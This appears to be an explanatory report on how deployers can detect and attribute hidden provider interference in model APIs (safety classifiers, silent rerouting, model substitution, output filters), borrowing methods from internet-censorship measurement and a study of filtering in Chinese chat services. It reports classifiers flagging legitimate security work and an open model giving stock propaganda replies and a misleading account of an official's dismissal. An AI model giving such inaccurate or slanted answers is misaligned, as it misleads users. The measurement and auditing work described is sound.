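# Detecting and attributing hidden provider interference in AI model APIs

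## What lies between an application and its model, and what can go wrong there

Many companies that build products on large language models (programs that write text or code one small piece at a time) don't run the models themselves, but pay to send each request over the internet to another company's application programming interface, or API. The provider is the company that trains the model or serves it through the API, and the deployer is the company or person who builds a product on it. Requests may also go through a gateway, a third party that passes them on to one or more providers and often resells access.

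The deployer sees only the requests it sends and the responses it receives. Everything else happens on other people's machines, so when answers get worse, it can be very hard to say why. Ready (2026) had just read that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with some AI development work without telling the user. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready asked how a developer who gets a bad answer could tell whether the cause was a confused model, poor context or a hidden policy.

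### The path of one request

Take a company that sells a tool for reviewing code. A customer pastes in a function and asks whether an attacker could exploit it.

Before a request leaves the company's servers, the tool adds its own instructions to the question, chooses settings and names a model. A careless release can change any of these. Some deployers also run their own routing software, such as LiteLLM, which has a setting that sends a request to another group of models once the chosen one has failed a set number of times. This is called a fallback, and the substitute is usually a weaker model. A deployer who has forgotten the setting may well blame the provider for its effects.

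The request may then go to a gateway, which chooses among the companies that serve the model. Several companies can serve the same open-weight model, since anyone can download and run its parameters. According to the *Provider Routing* documentation of one gateway, OpenRouter, it picks a company at random for each request by default, favoring those with better price, speed and reliability. If the request fails, OpenRouter picks again from the rest. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore run on different companies' machines. If no company supports a setting that the deployer asked for, such as a fixed output format, the request goes ahead without it. OpenRouter publishes all this, and deployers can override most of it.

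A dishonest reseller can produce much the same effect. Budget models cost far less than flagships, and *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing resellers, identifies this price gap as the incentive to silently substitute a budget model for a flagship. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with sellers who use a cheaper model for only a fraction ρ of requests, which no single response can reveal. At ρ = 0.1, a deployer who repeats a suspicious request has a 90% chance of reaching the real model and concluding that nothing is wrong.

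The provider's software inspects the request before passing it to the model. This software often includes a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and can trigger a block or a fallback. A question about exploiting a function could easily trigger one. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI warns API customers that they can temporarily lose access, with the error code "cyber_policy", if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, and that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security work. If the deployer has not given its end users separate identifiers, one user's behaviour can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

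A provider's policy block can look like an ordinary fault. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, an August 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted a block that had the type "invalid_request_error" and gave the real reason only in the message text. Software that records only the type will group such a block with the deployer's own formatting mistakes. OpenAI may also hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, and if the request fails them, no text arrives. According to an earlier OpenAI help page, after many risky-looking requests these checks could run on everything an account sent, whatever the subject. To the customer, this looks like a slow or dead connection. Ordinary faults look the same. For about 18 minutes on 5 March 2026, about 30% of requests to one OpenAI model in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot failed, which GitHub attributed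 to an issue at the provider in *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026).

The provider may also add its own text before the deployer's. This hidden system prompt, which the deployer cannot read, might set the tone or tell the model to stay vague on a chosen subject. Even an innocent edit to it can change answers on every subject. In *Feature Request*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, developers accept that the prompt is hidden and ask only for a dated version whose behaviour will not change after they publish their results.

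The next step is routing, which determines which model gets the request. The post *Ask HN* (2026) recounts how, on 12 February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging, requested GPT-5.3-Codex and found "gpt-5.2" in the response's model field. The likely reason was that OpenAI's cybersecurity checks sent flagged users to the older model. OpenAI planned to notify these users but was not yet doing so, according to a company statement that a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a notice in the product and dozens of reports that the classifier had flagged legitimate work. Rerouting can also work around a fault. In July, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted traffic meant for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model's provider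 kept returning errors.

A provider can also change the model itself by retraining it, replacing it or storing its parameters in a coarser numerical format. Whether the deployer should expect this depends on the model name in the request. Some names, called snapshots, are tied to one fixed version, while others, called aliases, can be moved to a different version. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias "chat-latest" moved on 6 August 2026. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated version, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot.

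Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's output. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the model's learned parameters), but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. This is plausible, but Anthropic counts safety classifiers as infrastructure, so the term covers deliberate policy changes as well as accidental changes in behavior.

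The model does not produce an answer in one go. At each step it gives every candidate token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and the serving software draws one at random with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how far the draw favours the leaders. Suppose only "Yes" and "Sorry" are in the running for the first token, and "Yes" scores one point higher. At T = 1 the answer begins with "Sorry" 27% of the time; at T = 0.3, about 3%. Everything after that token builds on it. A provider could weaken answers here by changing the temperature or steering the draw, and a misconfigured server could do it by mistake.

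Finally, the provider can check the answer on its way out. Since November 2026, the Chinese provider DeepSeek has offered deployers an optional review of input and output that returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk, according to its *Change Log*. Some OpenAI customers may get the "cyber_policy" error in the middle of a streamed answer. A dropped connection or a length limit the deployer set too low also leaves a partial answer on the screen.

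### What counts as upstream interference

Upstream interference is a deliberate act by a provider or gateway that blocks, alters or weakens the response a deployer's request would otherwise get. "Deliberate" here means that the party intended the effect on the answer, not merely the action that caused it. If an engineer installs faster software on purpose and garbles some answers by accident, that is a bug. The baseline for comparison is the answer the named model would give within the advertised quota and in the advertised numerical format. An alias stands for whatever version is current, so moving it to another version does not depart from this baseline.

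Calling something interference does not imply that it is wrong. Blocking a request for a working cyberattack is interference, and most people would want it. The definition covers both visible interference, which the provider discloses to the deployer in the response or a notice, and hidden interference, which it does not disclose. Some cases fall in between. In February, for example, anyone who read the logs could see the Codex rerouting, but few users read them.

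Blocking is easier to notice than weakening. A block produces an error, a refusal (an answer that declines the request) or silence, and a deployer can count those. Weakening produces a worse answer, so somebody has to judge its quality. Request-specific interference is also harder to detect than general interference. Tests that ask for recipes will never reveal a filter on questions about exploits, whereas a cheaper model served under the same name affects both kinds of request. Hidden, request-specific weakening is therefore the hardest case to detect, because it leaves no errors to count and routine tests miss it.

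A provider can turn on a prompt, router or classifier at serving time, for an hour or for one customer, whereas changes made in training are stored in the weights and go wherever the weights go. When the weights are open, this difference can help an investigator tell the two apart, because a trained refusal should persist when another company hosts the same model, while a serving-time filter should not.

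The definition of interference includes some redirects that providers announce openly. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model and pointed the old name at the new V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek (2026) also announced that four days later requests for the larger V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash as well, citing tests by several parties that had put the new model ahead. Users objected, and the company kept V4 Pro running. Such a redirect is interference because the provider intends to change which model answers, and DeepSeek's reversal showed that V4 Pro's users would otherwise have kept getting V4 Pro. But the redirect is announced and applies to all users, so it doesn't deceive anyone who reads the notice. Providers can instead announce a shutdown date and recommend a replacement, as is common in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which leaves the deployer to choose the new model name.

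A refusal that the model learned in training is not provider interference. When OpenAI introduced a different method for GPT-5, it said it had previously trained its production models either to comply fully with a prompt or to refuse it. If such a model declines the question about the exploitable function, the refusal is the named model's own answer. The refusal does count as interference if the provider retrains the model to refuse and leaves the new version under a snapshot's name. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses a broader category, "proprietary alignment", which includes any provider-controlled mechanism, from training, fine-tuning or deployment, that shapes answers to suit the organisation's objectives. That suits the paper's aim of finding models that deviate from their peers, but it is too broad for a deployer who wants to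 know whether somebody altered the answer of the model it chose.

Rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period, also fall outside the definition when applied at their published level. OpenAI says they help keep access fair and reliable, and the customer never bought requests beyond the cap. A provider would be interfering if it quietly lowered one customer's cap because of what that customer asked about, but the customer might see the same error message.

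Whether serving a model in a lower-precision numerical format counts as interference depends on what the seller advertised. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter, and OpenRouter warns that this can degrade answers to some prompts. A seller that advertises 4 bits can serve 4 bits without interfering, but if it advertises 16 and knowingly serves 4, its interference is general and hidden. OpenRouter also lists some formats as "unknown". The definition doesn't settle those cases, because the seller promised nothing about the format, so a deployer who cares about it would do better to filter those sellers out.

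### Five rival explanations

Suppose the code-review tool starts to give vague answers about exploits. Five explanations compete:

- The deployer's own change: someone rewrote the tool's instructions last week, or its own fallback setting came into play.
- Chance variation: the model sometimes answers this question well and sometimes does not, and the customer had an unlucky draw.
- A provider bug: a fault in the serving software damages answers, and nobody intended it.
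- A general silent change: the provider or gateway changed the model or its serving for everyone, under an unchanged name and without notice.
- A filter aimed at certain requests: the provider or gateway blocks, reroutes or weakens requests about exploits, or those from certain accounts.

A filter aimed at a particular kind of request is always interference, even when it catches harmless work by mistake, because someone chose to act on requests of that kind. A general silent change is interference only if someone intended to alter the answers, as when a reseller swaps in a cheaper model, and not when a provider's routine software update shifts them slightly.

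Silent changes seem common enough to take seriously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the published weights to stay the same.

### Telling a change from bad luck

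A model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random draw). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same verdict of refusal, partial help or full compliance every time. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, verdicts still varied for 13% to 24% of prompts. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, they varied for 5% to 12%, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. Verdicts varied less for clear-cut requests than for borderline ones. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for larger commercial systems, but one refusal after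 one good answer is weak evidence of interference.

Repeating a request helps distinguish a real change from chance. The evidence can be measured with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. Suppose the deployer sends the exploit question ten times on Monday and gets ten answers, then ten times on Tuesday and gets seven answers and three refusals. If nothing changed between the days, each refusal was equally likely to fall on any of the twenty requests, and the chance that all three fell on Tuesday is (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 0.11. With five refusals on Tuesday, the chance is about 0.016. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, the threshold Arbabi and Kerschbaum use, so five refusals would be significant here but three would not.

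A p-value of 0.016 does not mean that the provider is innocent with probability 0.016. A low p-value is also weaker evidence when someone runs many tests. If no model had changed, testing 189 endpoints once each at the 0.05 threshold would still raise about nine false alarms, called false positives. *API-TAIL*'s test for substituted models gave false positives in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 honest endpoints.

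Some false positives are systematic, so more data will not remove them. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's hidden system prompt can change the output enough that a text-based test reports a substituted model, even when the provider is serving the model it advertised.

An investigator therefore has to establish, in this order, whether something changed, where in the chain it changed, and whether the change was intentional. Statistics can answer the first question. The second requires comparisons, such as sending the same request through the gateway and directly to the provider. Neither method reveals intent, so the investigator usually needs documents or an admission. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied when asked that they could not share details, and that Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

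## How internet censorship is measured, and what carries over

Researchers who measure internet censorship have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. When a web page fails to load, a government may have blocked it, the site's server may have crashed, or the connection may be poor, and the user often can't tell which. *ICLab* (Niaki, Cho and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes overt censorship, where the user sees a notice called a block page, from covert censorship, where the censor causes an error that could have an innocent explanation. Yemen has used block pages for pornography, which is illegal there, and errors for political sites that are legal but disfavoured.

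Three projects collect much of the public data. OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, gives volunteers an app that tests websites over their own connections. OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* reports more than 3 billion measurements from 245 countries and territories since 2012. ICLab works mostly through commercial VPN servers, which relay a researcher's traffic from inside another country. Censored Planet sends requests to public machines, such as web servers and name servers, and infers blocking from their responses, so it needs no volunteers. *Censored Planet* (2020) reports testing 2,000 domains and addresses a week using more than 95,000 of these machines.

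### One web test, step by step

A web test starts from a test list, the set of sites to try. OONI uses lists from the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto. ICLab combines the 500 most popular sites worldwide with global and country-specific lists of sensitive sites. The choice of list affects the findings. Niaki and colleagues found that in Saudi Arabia, pornography was the most heavily blocked category among the popular sites, but news was the most heavily blocked on the country-specific list.

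OONI's app tests each site in stages. It identifies the name server that the volunteer's device uses, looks up the site's numeric address there, connects to that address, sets up encryption and requests the page. A control server on a network without censorship tries the same site. OONI labels the measurement an "anomaly" if the two results differ at any stage, for example if the name servers give different addresses or only the control server can connect. According to OONI's *Web Connectivity*, the results differ at the page stage if the volunteer's request fails, the status codes differ, or the length, header names and title all differ.

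The stage at which a test fails is a clue to the blocking method. On 13 February 2023 someone in Pakistan tested dw.com, the site of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The app got the right address and connected, but the connection broke right after the first encryption message, which carries the site's name in readable form. This suggests equipment that reads site names and cuts connections to certain sites. One broken connection could still be an accident, so OONI looks for the same error on the same network over time. When it tested twitter.com on 228 Russian networks between mid-February and mid-March 2023, most measurements were anomalies, which is very hard to explain by bad connections.

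OONI labels a result "confirmed" only if the volunteer received a page that matches a known block page, or if the name server returned an address that OONI has already linked to censorship. These known page texts and addresses are called fingerprints, and people review them by hand. A timeout or a broken connection has no fingerprint, so most real blocking stays in the "anomaly" category. The proportion that OONI can confirm may well be shrinking, since block pages have become less common as more sites use encryption. OONI now also estimates how likely a site is to be "blocked", "down" or "OK" on a given network in a given period.

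Even a confirmed block can be attributed to the wrong country. OONI's data include a confirmed block of the BBC in Australia, recorded because the volunteer's device was using a Russian name server. The app can also report the wrong location. OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* reports that in 7.41% of 16,139 samples from March 2025, the country or network reported by the app did not match the address it was connecting from. Most of these mismatches probably came from people using VPNs.

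### Removing false alarms

ICLab made 53.9 million measurements of 45,565 web addresses in 2017 and 2018, from 281 vantage points in 62 countries. It found blocking of 3,602 addresses in 60 countries, but had to discard a very large number of suspicious events to reach that result.

Large sites have many servers and direct visitors to a nearby one, so a name lookup that returns a different address from the control's is weak evidence of manipulation. If the vantage point was told that a site did not exist, ICLab counted this as manipulation only if its controls had consistently found the site over the seven days around the test. This avoided blaming a censor for a site that had just closed. If both the vantage point and the controls got a working address, ICLab counted manipulation when a group of sites shared one address at the vantage point but belonged to more than 11 separate networks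 in the control lookups. In ICLab's own cross-check, this rule gave a false alarm about once in 10,000 cases.

Forged replies needed an even stricter filter. Some censors can't stop the real server's reply but can send a fake one that arrives first. ICLab recorded all the traffic, including both replies. But some ordinary servers also send two slightly different replies, so Niaki and colleagues required a second sign of censorship, such as a command to close the connection or the text of a known block page. They counted 19.5 million apparent forgeries and confidently attributed only 0.7% of them to censorship. They also ignored any anomaly that appeared only once for a given address in a given country, such as a broken connection to an airline's site from the United States.

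Because of this caution, ICLab's totals are better read as a minimum. Its main results leave out about 15.6 million failed connections that it classed only as "probable censorship", although spot checks suggested that many were real censorship.

The most instructive false alarm came from South Korea, where someone was inserting a tracking script into web pages. This was real interference but not censorship, and all of ICLab's methods for detecting forged replies and block pages flagged it. The script appeared in 5–30% of all test pages, whatever their subject, while censorship in the country affected under 1% of tests and focused on topics such as pornography and North Korean propaganda.

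Niaki and colleagues also checked OONI's results from August and September 2018 and judged that 74% of its anomalous page responses were false positives. They used ICLab's own block-page detector, which can miss unfamiliar block pages, so the true rate may be lower. The figure is also old, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an anomaly means a page was blocked.

OONI's control tests the same site from another place, whereas Censored Planet's control asks the same machine about a harmless site, such as example.com. Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis*, show why this helps. On 9 August 2020, when Belarus shut down much of its internet, failures in the tests of sensitive sites rose about a hundredfold, which would have looked like a wave of website blocking without a control. Failures in the control tests also rose, by about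 tenfold, and Censored Planet doesn't count a failure as censorship if its control also failed.

Sundara Raman and colleagues also keep fingerprints of responses that have innocent explanations, such as a page that turns away suspected bots. In their web data for January to September 2022, about 22 times as many responses matched one of these fingerprints as matched a known block page. Sometimes the block is real, but the obvious suspect did not impose it. In April 2021, they looked up 75 American government and military domains. About 98% of lookups from the United States succeeded, compared with 36% from China. But 19% of the lookups from China failed with an error that earlier work had traced to American name servers refusing requests from China.

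### Different results within one country

Deliberate blocking can be inconsistent, so patchy failures may not be faults. *Pathfinder* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by sending requests that named a censored site but went to the researchers' own servers, which always returned the same page. If the sender got anything else, something along the way had interfered. When a request timed out, the researchers retried it up to four times before counting it as blocked.

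Measurements over 60 weeks from more than 144,000 vantage points in 120 countries showed at least some inconsistency between routes in 110 of those countries. In India, filters blocked 8.4% of requests to a server in Bahrain but 37–60% of requests to servers elsewhere. Blocking also varied by hosting company. In South Korea, filters blocked 99% of requests to servers at Amazon, 77% at Microsoft and 32% at Google, even though the servers were in the same cities. The requests crossed different networks, which did not all filter the same way.

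Censorship can also depend on the technical form of a request. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) reports that a group of corporate name servers in Thailand had a censorship rate of 9.28% for standard lookups over IPv4, the older internet address system, and about 1% over the newer IPv6.

### From websites to model APIs

For a model API, the test list becomes a set of prompts. The company with the code-review tool would need quite a few questions about exploits and quite a few ordinary questions about the same code, because, as Niaki and colleagues point out, testing one blocked address can show that a filter exists but not what its policy is.

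In tests of model APIs, the equivalent of a vantage point is an account, a region, an interface or a host. If the investigator changes two of these at once, a difference in the answers could come from either. Vantage points can also be unrepresentative. Data centre networks may filter less than home networks, which is another reason to treat ICLab's figures as a minimum. Similarly, a new test account may get normal answers while the provider restricts a customer's account because of its history.

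Investigators also need to check their own setup. The blocking rate that ICLab measured in Kenya jumped from about 0.4% to 10% in March 2017, when its device there spent the month on a network with an unusually aggressive commercial filter. A deployer could similarly mistake the effects of its own fallback setting for interference by the provider.

The counterpart of a block page is a canned refusal text or a specific error code, such as OpenAI's "cyber_policy". ICLab's technique of looking for many sites at one address is useful here too. If twenty unrelated prompts all return the same sentence, word for word, a filter is a likely source, because a model's own wording usually varies. This isn't proof, since a model can learn a stock phrase in training. Carefully written fingerprints seldom raise false alarms, but they can't catch anything that nobody has described yet, as Duncan and Chen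 (2022) explain in *Detecting Network-based Internet Censorship via Latent Feature Representation Learning*.

Both kinds of control carry over to model APIs. A deployer can send the same prompt to a reference copy of the model, such as open weights on its own machine, and can send harmless prompts through the suspect account. If the answers to harmless prompts also get worse, an outage or a general change is more likely than a filter on exploits. A filter is the better explanation if only the answers to exploit questions get worse, and only through the suspect account.

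The distinction between "anomaly" and "confirmed" is worth keeping for AI APIs. A repeated difference from the control is an anomaly. An investigator should call interference confirmed only with evidence such as a policy error code, a notice or an admission. Inconsistent results don't rule out a filter, since a gateway may route requests to several companies and perhaps only one of them applies it.

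### Where the comparison breaks down

Most web pages are stable enough that OONI can usually get useful evidence by comparing a page's length and title with the control's, though some sites vary by country, such as match.com, which sends British visitors to a separate site. Two good answers from the same model, however, may differ in length and have hardly a sentence in common. The investigator therefore has to compare many answers with many others, using a two-sample test, which estimates whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

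Repeating a test also proves less with a model than with a website. Suppose an ordinary web request fails by accident 1% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If an untouched model refuses a borderline prompt 60% of the time, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Web failures can cluster, as they do during an outage, so the real chance of five in a row is higher than one in ten billion. But a working website doesn't refuse most requests at random, as an untouched model can with a borderline prompt.

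A deployer testing a closed model also lacks a control. Liang and colleagues knew exactly what an untouched reply looked like because they had written it themselves. A deployer can get fairly close to this with open weights, but the provider controls every copy of a closed model. The deployer can compare today's answers with saved ones, or try the model through another cloud company, but the provider's filters may have been in place in both cases.

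The most fundamental difference is who interferes. A network censor sits between the user and a website, and neither needs to cooperate with it. ICLab can therefore catch a forged reply next to the real one, and other researchers can trace how far a request travels before something stops it. A gateway also sits in the middle, but a provider is the endpoint itself. It sends one reply, and the deployer can't see what shaped it. The closest equivalent on the web is a site that turns away visitors from certain countries. Sundara Raman and colleagues filter out such cases to avoid mistaking them for network censorship, whereas a deployer needs to detect this kind of interference by the endpoint.

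The provider also knows which account sends each prompt. Some web hosts mistake Censored Planet's tests for an attack and block them. A provider could recognise a set of test prompts and, deliberately or not, treat them differently from a customer's traffic.

### Throttling, the closest match to a weakened answer

In censorship research, the nearest thing to a weakened answer is throttling, which means slowing a connection without cutting it. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) classes throttling as a "soft" control that resembles normal network activity, and puts AI models that give answers aligned with a government's interests in the same class. A test that only checks whether a site is reachable will miss throttling. Ohlsen also notes, in *Throttling is a notoriously difficult occurrence to measure. Why?*, that "slow" is a relative term.

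The best-known case began on 10 March 2021, when Russia started slowing down Twitter to make it remove content. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, used eight connections inside Russia. On the only unaffected one, they recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter. They then replayed the recording between the Russian connections and a server at their own university, so that Twitter's servers were not involved. On the affected connections, speeds settled at 130–150 kilobits per second, at which the image would take over 20 seconds to download. They also replayed a copy with every bit of the content inverted, which kept the size the same but left nothing a filter could recognise. This copy was not slowed. Further tests showed that Twitter's name in the opening message was enough to trigger the slowdown. Of the 100,000 most popular domains, only twitter.com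 and Twitter's link shortener, t.co, were affected.

This is strong evidence of a rule aimed at Twitter. The researchers inferred central control from how similar the slowdown was across internet companies. The Russian regulator had itself announced the measure, so they didn't have to rely on measurement to establish who was responsible or whether it was intentional.

OONI tries to detect throttling from its routine tests. In *OONI throttling experiment*, @bassosimone focuses on slowdowns of ten times or more that affect particular sites, and warns that a single run isn't conclusive. Analysts have to compare many runs with earlier ones for the same site and network. The pattern of speeds also helps, because a deliberate limit tends to hold traffic near a fixed speed, while congestion is more erratic and may follow the time of day. Something similar might be true of AI models. If a provider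 reroutes questions about exploits to a weaker model, the quality of the answers should stay near that model's level, whereas problems caused by overload should come and go.

A deployer can adapt the replay experiment by pairing each exploit question with one that needs similar reasoning about the same code but never mentions an attack. Inverting the bits of a recording leaves its size unchanged, but rewording a question can change its difficulty, and the model may also be worse at exploits. A reference copy helps correct for this. Suppose graders accept 80% of the API's ordinary answers and 50% of its exploit answers, compared with 82% and 74% for the reference copy. The gap is 30 points on the API and 8 on the reference copy, which leaves 22 points that need another explanation, such as a filter. Unlike speed measurements, this calculation depends on graders, who must judge both sets of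 answers by the same standard.

A general slowdown can also hide a targeted one. On Tele2's 3G network in Russia, all uploads were already limited to about 130 kilobits per second. Xue and colleagues could not tell whether uploads to Twitter had a separate limit, so they left that connection out of their upload analysis.

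## Blocking in Chinese AI services, located stage by stage

In 2025 five Chinese chat services sent users' browsers more data than they showed on the screen, including parts of answers that they then blocked. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues used this extra data to work out where each service blocked sensitive questions. They presented their study, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. It covers DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu-Chat. All five are public websites, not APIs, though the APIs of DeepSeek and Alibaba return similar errors.

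### Reading the traffic

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions that might trigger censorship, such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each website five times. It opened a new chat each time so earlier questions could not affect the result, and left web search on. The program saved what appeared on the page, while the researchers decrypted and recorded the traffic between their own browser and the service.

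These services send any search results first, then send the answer in small pieces as the model writes it. The last thing to arrive before a block therefore shows how far the request got. If an error arrives before any results or text, the service probably blocked the question. If an error arrives after only search results, the block came after the search. If part of an answer arrives first, the model must have been running, and the service blocked the answer. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, for example, the traffic contained a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about inappropriate output.

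| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Sign of a block on the question | Sign of a block on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Pop-up suggesting another topic; no search or answer | Full answer arrives, but the page shows only part of it |
| Kimi | 117 | Content-filter error instead of an answer | Content-filter error partway through |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Content-filter error instead of an answer | Content-filter error partway through |
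| Qwen | 62 | Error marked "stage: input" | Error marked "stage: output" |
| Doubao | 14 | Pop-up and a fixed refusal | Answer breaks off into a fixed refusal, with a pop-up |

Some of these blocks are hard to recognize from the page itself. DeepSeek blocks a question without any warning, so a user could easily mistake the block for the model's own refusal. Ablove and colleagues ruled out a slow browser as the cause of Baidu-Chat's cut-off answers because the problem kept recurring with particular questions.

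The order of messages is imperfect evidence of the stage at which a block happened, because a server could write a whole answer, check it, and send only an error, which would look like a block on the question. Qwen's error messages include the stage, which removes this ambiguity for that service. For the others, the best supporting evidence is how regularly the blocks occurred.

### Regular and irregular blocks

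Whenever DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five runs. Qwen blocked 33 questions this way, for a total of 165 blocks. If each block had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of all 165 succeeding would be only about 4%. A fixed rule would produce this regularity, since the text of the question is the same in every run. The rules seem to differ by language. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts, but largely different ones in English.

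Blocks on the answer were far less regular. Counting each service separately, 349 questions lost an answer at least once, but only 29 of them (8%) did so in all five runs. (The paper's own breakdown by service adds up to 32, so the exact number is uncertain.)

A perfectly strict output filter can still produce this pattern. Suppose it removes every answer that names Xi Jinping, and the model names him in half its answers to a certain question. The filter will block all five answers only about 3% of the time, but at least one of them about 97% of the time. DeepSeek's filter consistently removed answers to the question of who leads China, which is hard to answer without naming him.

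Baidu-Chat blocked the most questions, but only one of its 504 blocks came as soon as the question arrived. In all other cases, it first started to prepare a web search, using the question as the search text. It then blocked 38 times before sending any results, all on the same 10 questions. Ablove and colleagues group these with blocks on the question because they work in much the same way, although they were less consistent, occurring 38 out of a possible 50 times. Another 69 blocks came after the search, when the server sent a refusal all at once instead of an answer in pieces. The remaining 396 blocks were on the answer.

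On some services, blocking was also more common when the model searched. Excluding questions blocked on arrival, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. These figures don't show that searching caused the blocks. The search results may have brought sensitive material into the answers, but DeepSeek's software determined when to search and may have searched more often on sensitive subjects.

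Ablove and colleagues had also tested from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, and again found that blocks on the question were consistent. They did not test from mainland China, where the filters may differ.

### Running the weights without the service

An observer can tell from the traffic that a filter acted, but not whether training had already shaped an answer that got through. In one of five runs, Qwen described the dismissal of China's foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials. Nothing in the traffic distinguished that run from the other four, in which Qwen reported the dismissal.

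If a model's weights are open, an investigator can run it outside the provider's service and see which refusals remain. For a fair comparison, the local and hosted versions must be the same model, with the same settings as far as possible.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes the "risk control system" around the hosted model. Software checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven rules, one of which requires compliance with local laws and policies. V3's verdict determines whether the service retracts the answer. This two-step design would help explain why the service blocks answers irregularly, because the keyword match depends on the question but the verdict depends on what R1 wrote.

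The company tested 1,120 safety questions, half in Chinese and half in English. R1 alone declined 5.6% of them. Turning on the risk control system raised that to 27.3%, an increase of about 22 percentage points, and lowered the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%. The questions dealt with discrimination, crime and similar harms, so the figures are weak evidence about political censorship.

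In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied political censorship in the openly released R1 model. They drew their topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and generated others with a language model. To exclude questions that any cautious model would refuse, they dropped those that at least one of three non-Chinese models treated as harmful, then kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored.

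That set includes only questions that R1 censored, so it can't be used to calculate how often R1 censors each subject. To measure this, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions for 66 of the subjects, and more than 90% of the questions for 86 of them.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it censored a question, it typically skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply. In 97.3% of cases the reply was a positive statement about China, such as the claim that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory, and in the rest it was a refusal. These replies came from the released model, without the filters of DeepSeek's chat service, so training is the likely source.

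One of the stock refusals begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Ablove and colleagues received the same sentence 36 times from DeepSeek's website as an ordinary answer and did not count it as a block. R1 probably learned the sentence in training, but an investigator could easily mistake it for a sign of a filter.

By contrast, most of the censorship of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on the company's official website seems to have come from the service rather than the model. Run locally on the same questions, the model clearly refused only 13. The website was much stricter with the same model, though Naseh and colleagues give no figures for it.

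It is easy to run the local test on the wrong model. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) ran an eight-billion-parameter version of R1 on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. This version was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training another company's model on R1's outputs. Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled model of this size censored only 0.25% of the questions that full R1 had censored. Fortune's test therefore provides almost no evidence about R1's own weights, and it does not show that all of R1's censorship was in the online service.

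### The same split in commercial APIs

Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, encountered service filters while testing models on company annual reports. DeepSeek's API rejected five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company, with the error "Content Exists Risk". The questions covered only matters such as revenue growth, but the company's report quotes a speech by Xi. The API rejected the same five questions for three different DeepSeek models, which points to a shared filter in front of them.

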